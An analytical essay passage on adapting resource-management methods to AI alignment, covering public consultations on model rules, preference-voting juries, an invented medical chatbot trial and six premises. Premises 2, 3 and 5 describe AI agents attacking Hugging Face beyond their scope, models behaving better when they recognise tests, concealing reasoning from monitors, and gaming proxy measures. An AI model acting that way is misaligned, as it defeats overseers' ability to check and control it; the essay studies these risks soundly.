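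Many researchers argue that developers can't finish aligning a system before they release it. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) warns that a fixed objective may fail once values or circumstances change. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes alignment as something people recalibrate throughout a system's life, and calls for more research with people instead of simulations. Recalibration could take the form of either adaptive management or trial and error.

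### Proposals with a similar structure

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two reasons why a developer may not know how a system should behave. Under *normative uncertainty*, a standard exists but the system hasn't learned it yet, while under *normative indeterminacy* there is no agreed standard. For example, if patients already have a settled view about when a chatbot should name a disease, a good survey will reveal it. If most of them have never thought about it, or if patients and doctors hold incompatible views, more data about their preferences won't produce a standard, and somebody has to make one. Adaptive management needs uncertainty that can be reduced by learning more, and only normative uncertainty is of that kind.

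Dobbe and colleagues think that alignment researchers too often assume human values have a precise description that a machine can find. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, in which two options may matter about equally, yet neither is better and they aren't exactly tied, because they are good in such different ways. The choice between a quick medical answer and a private one might be an example. Chang was writing about one person's choice, but Dobbe and colleagues argue that when the options affect many people with unequal power, the choice becomes political and developers shouldn't make it on everyone's behalf.

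Under one proposal, developers would commit publicly to an account of whom the system serves, what it is for and how people will evaluate it, and would keep channels open for dissent. Dissent here means deliberate feedback that is new to the developers and challenges the consensus behind the design. For example, a deaf patient might complain that "phone your doctor" is useless advice. The complaint would barely change the average of ten thousand ratings, but it points to an objective that nobody had listed. Such feedback is a good way to start double-loop learning. It is less useful for disputes about facts, because developers learn from an objection that someone dislikes a rule, but not how the rule affects patients.

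Gilbert and other researchers later proposed Reward Reports, in which developers describe what they have set a learning system to optimise. Developers would update these reports after deployment. A dated record would help outsiders see what a revision was meant to achieve, if the developers wrote down the expected effects before making it.

*Adaptive AI Alignment* (Fox, 2024) has less in common with adaptive management than its title suggests. Fox defines human intentions and values in terms of the biophysics of survival, and argues that alignment must be adaptive so that organisations can survive in changing environments. "Adaptive" here describes how an organisation copes with its surroundings. Fox recommends established resources such as technology standards and total quality management, a family of methods for continually improving an organisation's work. A manager could follow this advice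 without comparing competing predictions.

Users can notice failures that developers never hear about. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, designed a workshop to collect and discuss such failures. Two weeks beforehand, they gave 12 people who used language models as research assistants a "misalignment diary" to record what they had asked for, where the answer went wrong, what they did about it and whether that helped. The participants then met in four groups for about three hours each. Everyone presented two diary entries, and the group worked out why each failure mattered and which value was at stake. The members then grouped the problems, negotiated which one to tackle, and wrote a shared goal before sketching tools that might help them reach it.

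Many of the entries concerned plain errors, such as invented authors and broken links, but others were subtler. One participant asked broadly about movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Another asked for help with a research design, and the model objected to leaving out people in the middle of a mental health crisis. The remedies included a world map showing where an answer's material came from and sliders for trading one value against another. Some participants preferred to stop using the model for certain work, and Arzberger and colleagues consider that a legitimate way to deal with misalignment.

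The participants came from the researchers' academic networks, and the tools were never built, so the workshop can't show that any model would improve. The diaries could supply hypotheses, though. For example, the slavery entry suggests that a vague historical question gets a US-centered answer, which a developer could test by asking the same hundred questions with and without naming a country.

### What companies have tried

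In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Participants in the exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, could vote on principles and add their own. Around half of the resulting ideas overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had already written. The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The first showed less social bias in tests and was about as capable as the second.

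Anthropic chose the task and turned the votes into a finished text, but participants could add new statements to the ballot. The comparison between two models was also better than most companies manage, but it used test questions, so it couldn't show what happened to people who relied on the answers. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Alignment* that a principle such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities" leaves whoever applies it to decide what is good, which takes some of the power back from the public.

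OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) collected views from about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, who did not read the Spec. Researchers chose prompts on which reasonable people might differ and generated four answers to each. Each participant ranked the answers to between five and 20 prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Spec.

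The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it sounds, because the model had already learned from data about human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges, and may have agreed with people partly for that reason rather than because it followed the Spec. The Spec is also vague enough that a different model could apply it differently.

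OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into amendments. In one, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. In the other, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The automated method could handle far more responses, but it missed things the researcher noticed, such as people wanting the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

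OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. One adopted change concerned political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). The reviewers also sensibly weighed risks that participants had no reason to consider when judging one answer at a time, such as large-scale political persuasion. But OpenAI chose both the questions and which replies to act on. It also said that public input was less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users can't override.

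OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, but it did invite them back for a related study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 685 of the original participants and 297 new people ranked fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. The study tested whether criteria that the original participants had written or rated, such as "cite evidence" or "don't take sides", could predict which answers people would prefer.

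The scores predicted people's preferences to a limited extent. When two answers had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's average ordering about 75% of the time, so a developer who relies on them will be better at satisfying the crowd on average than at satisfying any particular person. Returning to the same people was still valuable, but they judged new answers and were not asked about the changes to the Spec.

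According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and "cross-functional stakeholders" approve the final version. These include research, product, safety and legal, so they are mostly the company's own departments. Public complaints, problems found in testing, new policies and new products prompt revisions. In the Spec, the company tries to describe behaviour it expects its models to reach within about three months.

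It also publishes tests of how well its models comply with each part of the Spec, and reports broad improvement. This monitoring supports single-loop learning, because a poor score can lead to different training. But compliance doesn't show whether a rule is good, since a chatbot could perfectly follow a medical rule that keeps sick people away from hospital.

Anthropic relied much more on its own staff and invited reviewers for the constitution it published in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Willison (2026) counted 15 outside reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. Outside reviewers can object to a draft, but only after its authors have decided what it is about.

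The new document replaced fairly rigid rules with reasoning from principles, but kept a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the text directly in training to generate examples and rank responses. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic promises to be open about where the model's behaviour departs from what the company intended, for example in the system cards that accompany new models. Like OpenAI's compliance scores, this reporting compares behaviour with the document and does not measure effects on users.

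Explaining principles can cover cases that a list of rules would miss, but it makes experiments harder. A developer can test a single rule on half its users, but if it rewrites several pages about honesty and care and the chatbot's medical answers change, it will struggle to tell which passage caused the change. Outsiders may also find the text harder to challenge. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude and says the document favours precision over accessibility, while OpenAI says the Model Spec is primarily for people.

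Two months after publishing the constitution, Anthropic released the results of a much larger consultation, in which nearly 81,000 users described their hopes and fears about AI. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says the company uses such research to change Claude's behaviour and its evaluations. Broad questions like these are a good way to discover objectives. To complete a cycle, Anthropic would have to publish which answers led to which changes, predict the effects of those changes, and ask some of the same people about the results.

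### When people still disagree

Consulting stakeholders can reveal a disagreement without resolving it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) rejects "the values of humanity" as a target, because no single set of values exists at a useful level of detail, and treats alignment as a negotiation. Researchers have proposed three main ways to conduct this negotiation: combining people's preferences by a voting rule, helping people deliberate towards shared principles, and letting systems differ between communities.

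Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, has worked out the voting approach in most detail. The system begins with a large set of human comparisons between answers, from which a computer learns a small number of scales that capture how people's preferences vary. A person's score for an answer is a weighted sum:

score = (weight 1 × answer's value on scale 1) + (weight 2 × its value on scale 2) + ...

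Here a weight describes one person's priorities and is unrelated to the hypothesis weights of adaptive management. Real scales are usually harder to interpret, but suppose there were only two, roughly corresponding to caution and speed. A referral has a value of 2 for caution and −1 for speed, and a diagnosis has −1 for caution and 2 for speed. Someone with weights of 0.3 for caution and 0.7 for speed would give the referral a score of −0.1 and the diagnosis a score of 1.1.

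These personal scoring formulas then serve as a jury. The chatbot drafts several answers, each simulated juror ranks them, and a voting rule selects the winner. Freedman favours instant runoff because adding a near-copy of an answer doesn't change the result, and language models produce many of these. As society changes, developers ask a new group a small selection of the original questions and calculate weights for its members, but keep the scales, which took the most resources to develop. Earlier work that Freedman cites found that ten comparisons could be enough to estimate one person's weights.

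Freedman tested the scheme on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, setting their priorities by hand. Juries of 30 answered questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules. The rules produced the same winner in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three when the jury mixed centuries. Freedman says the test is too small and artificial to establish a general pattern. The result is still what one would expect, since the choice of voting rule matters most when people are most divided. That is also when they most need a rule they can all accept.

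The proposal includes a limit on how far a jury can drift from the population it represents. Freedman assumes that developers recruit equal numbers of jurors in each round and keep those from the last *ω* rounds, and that the population's priorities shift by no more than *δ* between rounds. Then:

distance from current population ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ ÷ 2

Estimation error comes from misjudging individual jurors, and sampling error from having too few of them. The last term is the error added by keeping jurors from earlier rounds. If *δ* is 0.1 and the jury covers five rounds, this added error is at most 0.2. Keeping only the newest round removes it but leaves a fifth as many jurors, so sampling error will probably rise. Unlike the four mallard models, the calculation allows for a target that changes over time.

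The proposal does not allow for new kinds of concern. Suppose the original scales capture caution and speed, and ten years later people start to worry about losing the ability to judge their own symptoms. Jurors would have no scale for this worry, and the formula measures distance only along the original scales, so the error could grow while the calculated limit stayed the same. Adaptive managers have the same problem when every model in their set is wrong. A jury of this kind also follows public opinion even when it is misinformed. If a misleading news story turns people against referrals, the chatbot will stop referring them, even if this harms their health.

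Konya and colleagues try to prevent this by asking the public only about objectives and leaving the rules for reaching them to specialists. Their reason is that when someone rates a medical answer, the rating mixes what the person wants to happen with a guess about what the answer will cause.

In a test on mental health questions, about 300 Americans discussed what they wanted from a chatbot. GPT-4 drafted objectives from the statements that won support across different groups, and seven mental health experts refined them. About 300 other people then voted. The researchers kept an objective only if it had the support of more than 75% of voters overall and more than 66% in every group they checked, including each political party, religion and age band. Support for the final sets of objectives was between 96% and 98%.

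An earlier process that asked people to approve a mental health policy reached 76% support. Konya and colleagues suspect that people agree more easily on objectives when they don't have to agree on predictions. This is plausible and matches the experience of river managers. But the voting thresholds had also removed the objectives that divided people, and participants could support two objectives, such as safety and privacy, without saying how much of one they would give up for the other.

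The experts next wrote nine to 27 rules for each type of question and judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. A rule's score for an objective is the share of experts who expect it to help minus the share who expect it to hurt. If five of seven expect help and one expects harm, the score is 4/7 (about 0.57). The rules' average scores across the objectives ranged from 0.13 to 0.65. A language model then graded answers by how well they followed the rules, giving more weight to rules with higher scores. On 65 test answers, these grades had a correlation of 0.84 with the experts' own judgments.

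That shows the automatic grader can imitate the experts, but not whether the experts were right, because no one followed up with users to see if the favoured answers helped. A score of 0.13 means the experts were unsure or divided about a rule, which would have made it a natural candidate for an experiment. Still, separating objectives from predictions is the closest thing in alignment research to structured decision making, and it makes clear where a follow-up with users could be added.

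Other deliberative schemes are more ambitious about values. Meaning Alignment's *OpenAI x DFT* describes a trial, funded by OpenAI, in which 500 Americans considered how a chatbot should respond to divisive requests, such as one for advice about abortion. The organisers tried to identify the values that participants thought wisest and arrange them in a "moral graph" for training. People may well come to respect values they had not considered, but someone who believes abortion is killing can find an opponent's values thoughtful and still refuse to let the chatbot act on them.

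*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes that AI systems estimate what diverse stakeholders would agree to under the right conditions. Because real negotiation is slow and expensive, the system would use shortcuts and put more effort into decisions where accuracy matters more. This could be useful when a chatbot must respond within seconds and has no time to consult stakeholders. It is risky as a replacement for asking people, because they get no chance to reject an agreement that the system has only estimated. A developer could reduce this risk by occasionally holding the actual negotiation and checking whether the system had predicted its outcome.

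Joel Leibo and colleagues doubt that people need to converge at all, and would let AI systems follow the norms of different communities. OpenAI already does a little of this. Its Model Spec combines a small set of fixed rules with defaults that users can change, and the company has raised the possibility of several sets of defaults reflecting different value systems. Hitzig and colleagues collected data that illustrate the appeal of this approach. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the chatbot to leave out religious commentary, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context, and it could easily give them different answers.

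Letting each community choose its own rule works only while the effects stay within that community. *Participation Interfaces for Human-Centered AI* (2022) gives the example of a forest where a naturalist cares about ecology and a homeowner cares about clean air. They can't each have their own fire policy, because smoke from a fire that one allows would reach the other's house. Communities are also seldom unanimous. If a town's chatbot follows the majority's view of what teenagers may ask about sex, a teenager in that town has less freedom than one elsewhere, and may have had no say.

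Deliberation should probably come first, since it can resolve disagreements that rest on different predictions. Where the remaining differences affect only the people who hold them, separate defaults make more sense than a vote. A vote suits questions where everyone has to live with one answer, such as how many needless emergency visits a town will accept in return for fewer missed emergencies.

### An illustration: one full cycle for the medical chatbot

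No company is known to have run the following programme, and all its numbers are invented. It addresses the two doctors' disagreement about whether people who get no diagnosis from a chatbot will see a doctor or stay at home.

The developer pays an independent organisation to convene a panel of 60 people, including patients, carers, doctors, emergency staff, and people who never use chatbots but share a waiting room with those who do. The panel agrees on three objectives: people with urgent problems should get care quickly, others should avoid needless emergency visits, and nobody should have to give up medical records to get a useful answer. For this cycle, the third objective rules out the policy of diagnosing only from records.

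Users who consent to the study join one of two groups at random and stay in it. Each group gets a different chatbot policy. In the diagnosis group, the chatbot names likely causes and says how soon to seek care. In the referral group, it gives general information and recommends seeing a doctor. Both groups use the same version of the model, which directs anyone with an obvious emergency, such as crushing chest pain, straight to the emergency services. The experiment therefore concerns less obvious urgent problems.

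The main measure is the share of people with urgent problems who see a clinician within 48 hours. The "reassurance" hypothesis predicts that people who are given a likely diagnosis will consider the matter settled and delay seeing a clinician. According to the "prompting" hypothesis, a specific warning will get people to see one even if they would ignore a general warning.

| Hypothesis | Diagnosis group | Referral group | Difference |
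|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | 55% | 60% | −5 points |
| Prompting | 65% | 60% | +5 points |

Doctors judge which cases were urgent from the user's first message alone, without knowing the user's group. Later messages would bias them, because by then the two policies have shaped the conversation. Researchers contact every participant after three days, ask what care they sought, and check a sample of replies against clinic records. They also count emergency visits by people whose problems were not urgent, and report results separately for users who live far from a hospital.

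Once each group contains 2,000 urgent cases, the independent organisation publishes the result, which triggers one of four responses. If the diagnosis group is three or more points behind, the developer must withdraw that policy within a week. If it is three or more points ahead, and needless emergency visits have risen by less than two points, the developer must offer it to everyone. If urgent care improves but needless visits rise by more than that, the panel decides whether the gain is worth it, because the data can't be used to settle that question. If the difference is smaller, the referral policy stays in place and the researchers look for better hypotheses.

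With 2,000 cases in each group, chance typically moves the difference by about 1.5 points. If the reassurance hypothesis is right, the withdrawal trigger has about a 90% chance of going off. If the policies are equal, it has about a 3% chance of going off by mistake. With only 500 cases in each group, the chance of a false alarm would be about one in six, and the developer would have a reasonable excuse for ignoring the trigger.

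*Revisiting the objectives.* The panel meets again 12 months after the study begins, whatever the results. Half its members are from the original panel and can say whether the developer understood them. The other half are new and can raise concerns the first group missed. They read the results, a selection of real answers, and every complaint that didn't fit the existing objectives. Williams and Brown recommended a similar periodic review for the duck programme. The panel might learn, for example, that many people reached a clinic within 48 hours but left without treatment because they couldn't pay. Speed would then be a poor proxy for care, and the panel would have to choose a better measure before the next two policies were released.

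## Does the method carry over to AI? The premises tested

It is easy to make an invented programme work. Whether adaptive management suits real decisions about AI depends on an argument with six premises, which its advocates rarely set out in full:

1. Decisions about AI recur, and what developers learn from one model holds for the next.
2. People can see their mistakes and survive them.
3. Monitoring shows how an AI system really behaves.
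4. Somebody has enough control to act on the results.
5. Stakeholders can agree on objectives well enough to measure them.
6. Those objectives do not depend on the system that people are managing.

Four of these premises restate screening questions that Johnson and Pine would ask of any programme, and premise 2 comes from the conditions Holling's group set for trial and error. Nobody screens for premise 6 in wildlife management, because wildlife can't persuade hunters to change what they want. Any of the premises may be true of one decision about AI and false of another, so a good counterexample rules out only some uses of the method.

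### Premise 1: lessons from one model hold for the next

Developers release models often, so the decisions clearly recur, but the lessons may not last. The Harris Dam is the same dam every spring, whereas a developer that spends a year studying a model may no longer offer it when the results come in.

Anthropic's releases in 2026 give an idea of the speed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July. By 1 September the company had a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, ready for release, while outside reviewers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, were still working on the July models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out 14 weeks after 15 July, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*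 (2026) followed about two weeks later.

Testing before a release is faster but less thorough. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and ran a small number of tests. It based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on trends in earlier models. Anthropic also argues in its risk report that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. The report lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make that experience much weaker evidence.

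Lessons from earlier models did not fully carry over to a newer one at OpenAI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff who tried out a model trained for long-running tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. Tests may be falling further behind, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that abilities useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

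Still, a lesson can fade without becoming worthless, and Bayesian managers can allow for this. Suppose a developer has given one of two hypotheses a weight of 0.9, and there is a probability *r* that the next model resembles the last in the relevant respect. If it doesn't, the two hypotheses start level again:

starting weight for the next model = *r* × 0.9 + (1 − *r*) × 0.5

When *r* is 0.7, the weight falls to 0.78 for the next model and to 0.64 after three releases without another test. A developer who tests every model can build on earlier results, while one who tests every fourth model has to start almost from scratch.

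The value of *r* should be higher for lessons about people than for lessons about models. If developers find that giving patients a likely diagnosis makes them put off seeing a doctor, that finding may still hold after several releases, because it is largely about patients. A finding that a chatbot invents drug doses is about that particular chatbot. So premise 1 is fairly safe for questions about users, and for questions about models if developers can answer them in weeks.

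### Premise 2: people can see their mistakes and survive them

Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth (2022) argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that if people can align AI in the same way, humanity probably survives. In the futures where AI kills everyone, then, this process has usually failed, and Wentworth concludes that people who want to prevent extinction should concentrate on those futures.

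Two ways the method could fail were already familiar. AI abilities might leap so far that the first system after the leap has to be right the first time, or a system might behave well to deceive the people watching it. Wentworth adds several others that require neither a leap nor deception.

Training can hide problems instead of fixing them. If an executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, they may remove the messages and let the software fail silently, which leaves customers no better off. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same effect, because it corrects the faults that raters notice and leaves, or even favours, the ones they overlook. Even a model that isn't clever can earn the same reward for a confident wrong diagnosis as for a right one, if the rater believes it.

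People may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines someone who asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, builds it, finds that it works perfectly and shares the plans, without asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Testing it as a generator would not prompt them to ask. Asking an AI which questions to ask helps only people who can check the answer. A medieval lord, for example, could have watched someone make gunpowder and still not known which of two advisers to believe about it.

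Feedback can also come too late. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm appeared only after decades of widespread use, so a laboratory trial of an engine would not have revealed it.

These are good reasons to distrust a clean record, but the argument about where to concentrate effort is weaker. It depends on people iterating wherever iteration could work. Adaptive management has a poor record on this point, as Walters's stalled programmes showed. A future could go badly because nobody ran a feedback loop that would have worked. Failure is also a matter of degree. People can sometimes redesign a problem to get feedback sooner, for example by measuring lead in blood instead of waiting for the damage. Even if some decisive attempt has to succeed the first time, people can learn a lot from the attempts before it.

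The usual reply to Wentworth is staged deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if AI advances continuously, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI's handling of its long-running model is a fair example. After the failures, the company paused access, wrote new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done something similar. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring, reconsidered the tests' design, and resumed most of them within about two months.

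But AISI's incident happened at the testing stage, and the AI agents still took sustained action against real people. Staging keeps errors small only if the early stages are contained. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes an agent from another incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

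A small stage also misses rare failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, a developer needs a number of cases equal to about three divided by the failure's frequency. A trial of 100,000 conversations should reveal anything that happens more than once in about 33,000. If a failure is just rare enough for the trial to miss, and 40 million people a day ask a health question, about 1,200 of them will encounter it every day after full release. That is tolerable if each failure is minor and the developer keeps looking, but not if one failure can spread by itself or help someone to release a pathogen.

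According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, argued that the company's account of its approach favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That puts the burden of proof on the wrong side for rare and severe failures, because a small trial will hardly ever produce such evidence.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), which is sympathetic to iteration, asks whether developers could start with a somewhat powerful AI that accepts correction in familiar settings and work carefully towards one that accepts it everywhere. Its author takes the possibility seriously but still thinks that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail. Premise 2 is true of failures that are visible, fairly common and reversible. That covers many of the decisions developers make,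 but not the ones that worry Wentworth most.

### Premise 3: monitoring tells the truth

Peru's scientists undercounted small anchoveta, but not because the fish reacted to being counted. An AI system may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and it can do so without anything like a plan. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. Other studies in the same survey found that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know about it, and that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning can teach it to conceal things.

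In March, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and raised the possibility that evaluation awareness had weakened the company's alignment assessment. Anthropic listed evaluation awareness as a limitation in its August risk report. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models was low, but they questioned the company's methods and based their own conclusion mainly on the models' limited abilities. Limited abilities are an awkward basis for confidence because abilities change with each new model.

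The trend is also unfavourable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, call an agent monitorable to the extent that overseers can catch it when it does something undesirable. While testing models for AISI before release, they tracked the properties that make this possible and found that many were weakening, some faster than expected.

Bayes' rule shows why this is worse than ordinary measurement error. In a hypothetical example, a developer initially assigns a probability of 0.10 to a model being unsafe. An unsafe model does something forbidden in 5% of tasks, and a safe model never does. The model then passes every test.

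| Chance that an unsafe model recognises the tests and behaves well throughout | Weight on "unsafe" after 100 clean tests | After 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0007 | Practically zero |
| 20% | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 80% | 0.082 | 0.082 |

If the model can't recognise the tests, a hundred clean results bring the weight on the hypothesis that it misbehaves close to zero. If there is a 20% chance that it can, the weight stops falling at about 0.022, however many more tests of the same kind the developer runs. Ducks that survey crews miss by chance tend to average out over many counts, but repeating the same kind of test doesn't correct for misbehaviour that disappears whenever anyone tests for it.

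Developers can respond by making tests harder to recognise and by watching models in real use. They can also measure outcomes outside the model. In the medical trial, clinic records show whether patients saw a doctor, and they are just as accurate if the chatbot recognises that it is part of a study. Premise 3 therefore holds better for an AI system's effects on people than for what the system might do in new situations. That behaviour is hard to predict from controlled tests, and the OECD post on uncertainty also notes that such tests do not always show how a system will behave once people are using it.

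An accurate measurement can still be hard to act on. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. A threshold is not much use if well-informed people can't tell whether it has been crossed. Everyone else has less to go on, because according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence, METR reported, was open to several interpretations anyway.

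Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing safety claims is premature. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and a good score may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on that benchmark. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), in the Japanese outlet *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*, reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff roughly the same internal access as its own risk team, without keeping a veto over publication of their risk analysis. This access lets outsiders see more, but it can't make an ambiguous test result clearer.

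### Premise 4: somebody can act on the results

The duck programme works because hunters in the United States can't choose another regulator. AI has no equivalent of the Fish and Wildlife Service. Frost (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that China and Russia will not slow their AI programmes because of Western concerns, so unilateral restraint would put the West at a strategic disadvantage. Governments that might coordinate are mostly debating, drafting and waiting, according to Parekh's (2026) summary of New York Times coverage in *AI*. *Radical Optionality* adds that AI worsens the usual lag between technology and law, since even a system's developers may not know what it can do.

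Companies have nevertheless acted on bad results without waiting for their rivals. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside those companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. So competition doesn't make every response impossible, but it is still unproven that a company will hold back when doing so would mean losing the lead.

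*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that competition can help through a "race to the top". By showing that a company can build AI responsibly, he says, Anthropic raises the standard for everyone, and this works much better if it is at the frontier. He may be right, but if Anthropic's influence depends on staying at the frontier, acting on any trigger that would take it off the frontier would also undermine the strategy. The company then has a principled reason, as well as a commercial one, not to act on the trigger. Amodei defended dropping Anthropic's unilateral commitments as necessary for flexibility, which is also how agencies defend "as needed".

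Frost's objection applies where a rival gains from someone else's restraint, as in the training of more capable models. It has little force against a change in how a chatbot answers medical questions. Even then, the developer has only partial control over what advice people get, because they can ask another chatbot. If diagnosis reduces prompt visits by five percentage points, but 30% of the referral group get a diagnosis elsewhere and react to it as the diagnosis group does, the measured difference shrinks to 3.5 points. The chance that the trial's withdrawal trigger goes off then falls from about 90% to about 63%. Duck managers have the same difficulty with hunters, and they estimate the difference between the rule and the result. A developer could do the same by asking participants what else they consulted.

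### Premise 5: stakeholders can agree on objectives well enough to measure them

Like Dobbe and colleagues, Großmann doubts that "human values" describe a single target, since people may not agree on what a good outcome would be even for one decision.

The participants on the Bridge River also disagreed about how much electricity a fish was worth, yet they agreed on what to measure and on a programme of test flows. Premise 5 requires only this kind of agreement. People can sometimes reach it for AI too, as Konya and colleagues found with their mental health chatbot.

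Großmann considers a more general answer from Gabriel and Keeling, who accept that values differ and propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process. One can fairly object that this moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process, where the choice of voting rule alone can change the winner. But the new problem is usually easier, because people who will never agree on a question often accept the same way of deciding it. Dai and Xiao, whom Großmann also discusses, think developers can manage conflicting objectives jointly without resolving the conflict. Großmann agrees that developers can build useful systems this way and replies only that someone has to keep making the value judgments, which stakeholder panels exist to do.

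Measurement is the harder half of the premise. Wentworth quotes a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on how some goals are easy to measure while closely related ones are not. For example, it is easy to tell whether one has persuaded Bob to vote for Alice, but hard to tell whether one has helped him work out whether to vote for her. Trial and error will improve the persuasion and may damage the help. Wentworth adds that people in most fields know roughly what they want, whereas in alignment finding that out is a central part of the problem.

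Resource managers have also used measures that turned out to be poor, such as the maximum duck harvest. But training a model optimises for a measure far more intensely than a committee does. In one experiment that Großmann cites, researchers trained models against an imperfect stand-in for the true objective. As training went on, performance on the true objective improved and then got worse. Suppose the medical developer trained its chatbot to increase the share of urgent patients who see a clinician within 48 hours. The chatbot might learn to raise that share by frightening people, and the programme might then reward the developer with permission to offer the policy to everyone.

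The panel in the invented trial has some protection because it also counts needless emergency visits. A more general safeguard is never to train on the measure used to judge the result. Developers can follow this rule when the outcome is a clinic visit, but it helps little with an aim like leaving people better able to think for themselves, because nobody has a good measure of that to hold back.

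### Premise 6: the goals are independent of the system

A river seldom changes what people want from it, but an AI system can affect people's wishes much more directly because it talks to them, and to millions at once. Großmann uses the term *performative target shift* for the influence of an AI system's actions on the preferences and values by which people later judge it. The name comes from performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a house-price algorithm can affect house prices. Großmann suggests that people who deal with AI systems all day might gradually become more willing to let them act on their own.

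An invented example shows how much trouble this could cause. Half the people in a town want a chatbot that diagnoses, and half want one that refers them to a doctor. Each year, a fifth of those who dislike the current policy get used to it and come to prefer it. Whichever policy the developer chooses, support for it rises from 50% to 74% in three years, so the annual survey would seem to vindicate either choice.

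Freedman's simulated jury would not detect the problem. It would keep up with the town's changing priorities, and its error formula would give a reassuring result, because the formula measures the distance from what people want now without accounting for why they want it. The chatbot would be causing some of the drift that the formula treats as external.

One reply is that every policy does this a little. The Glen Canyon Dam let songbirds flourish along the Colorado, which gave people who enjoyed them a reason to oppose bringing back the old floods. Also, not every change of mind is a distortion. Someone who has had three years of good diagnoses has learned something, and it would be odd to insist on their earlier opinion.

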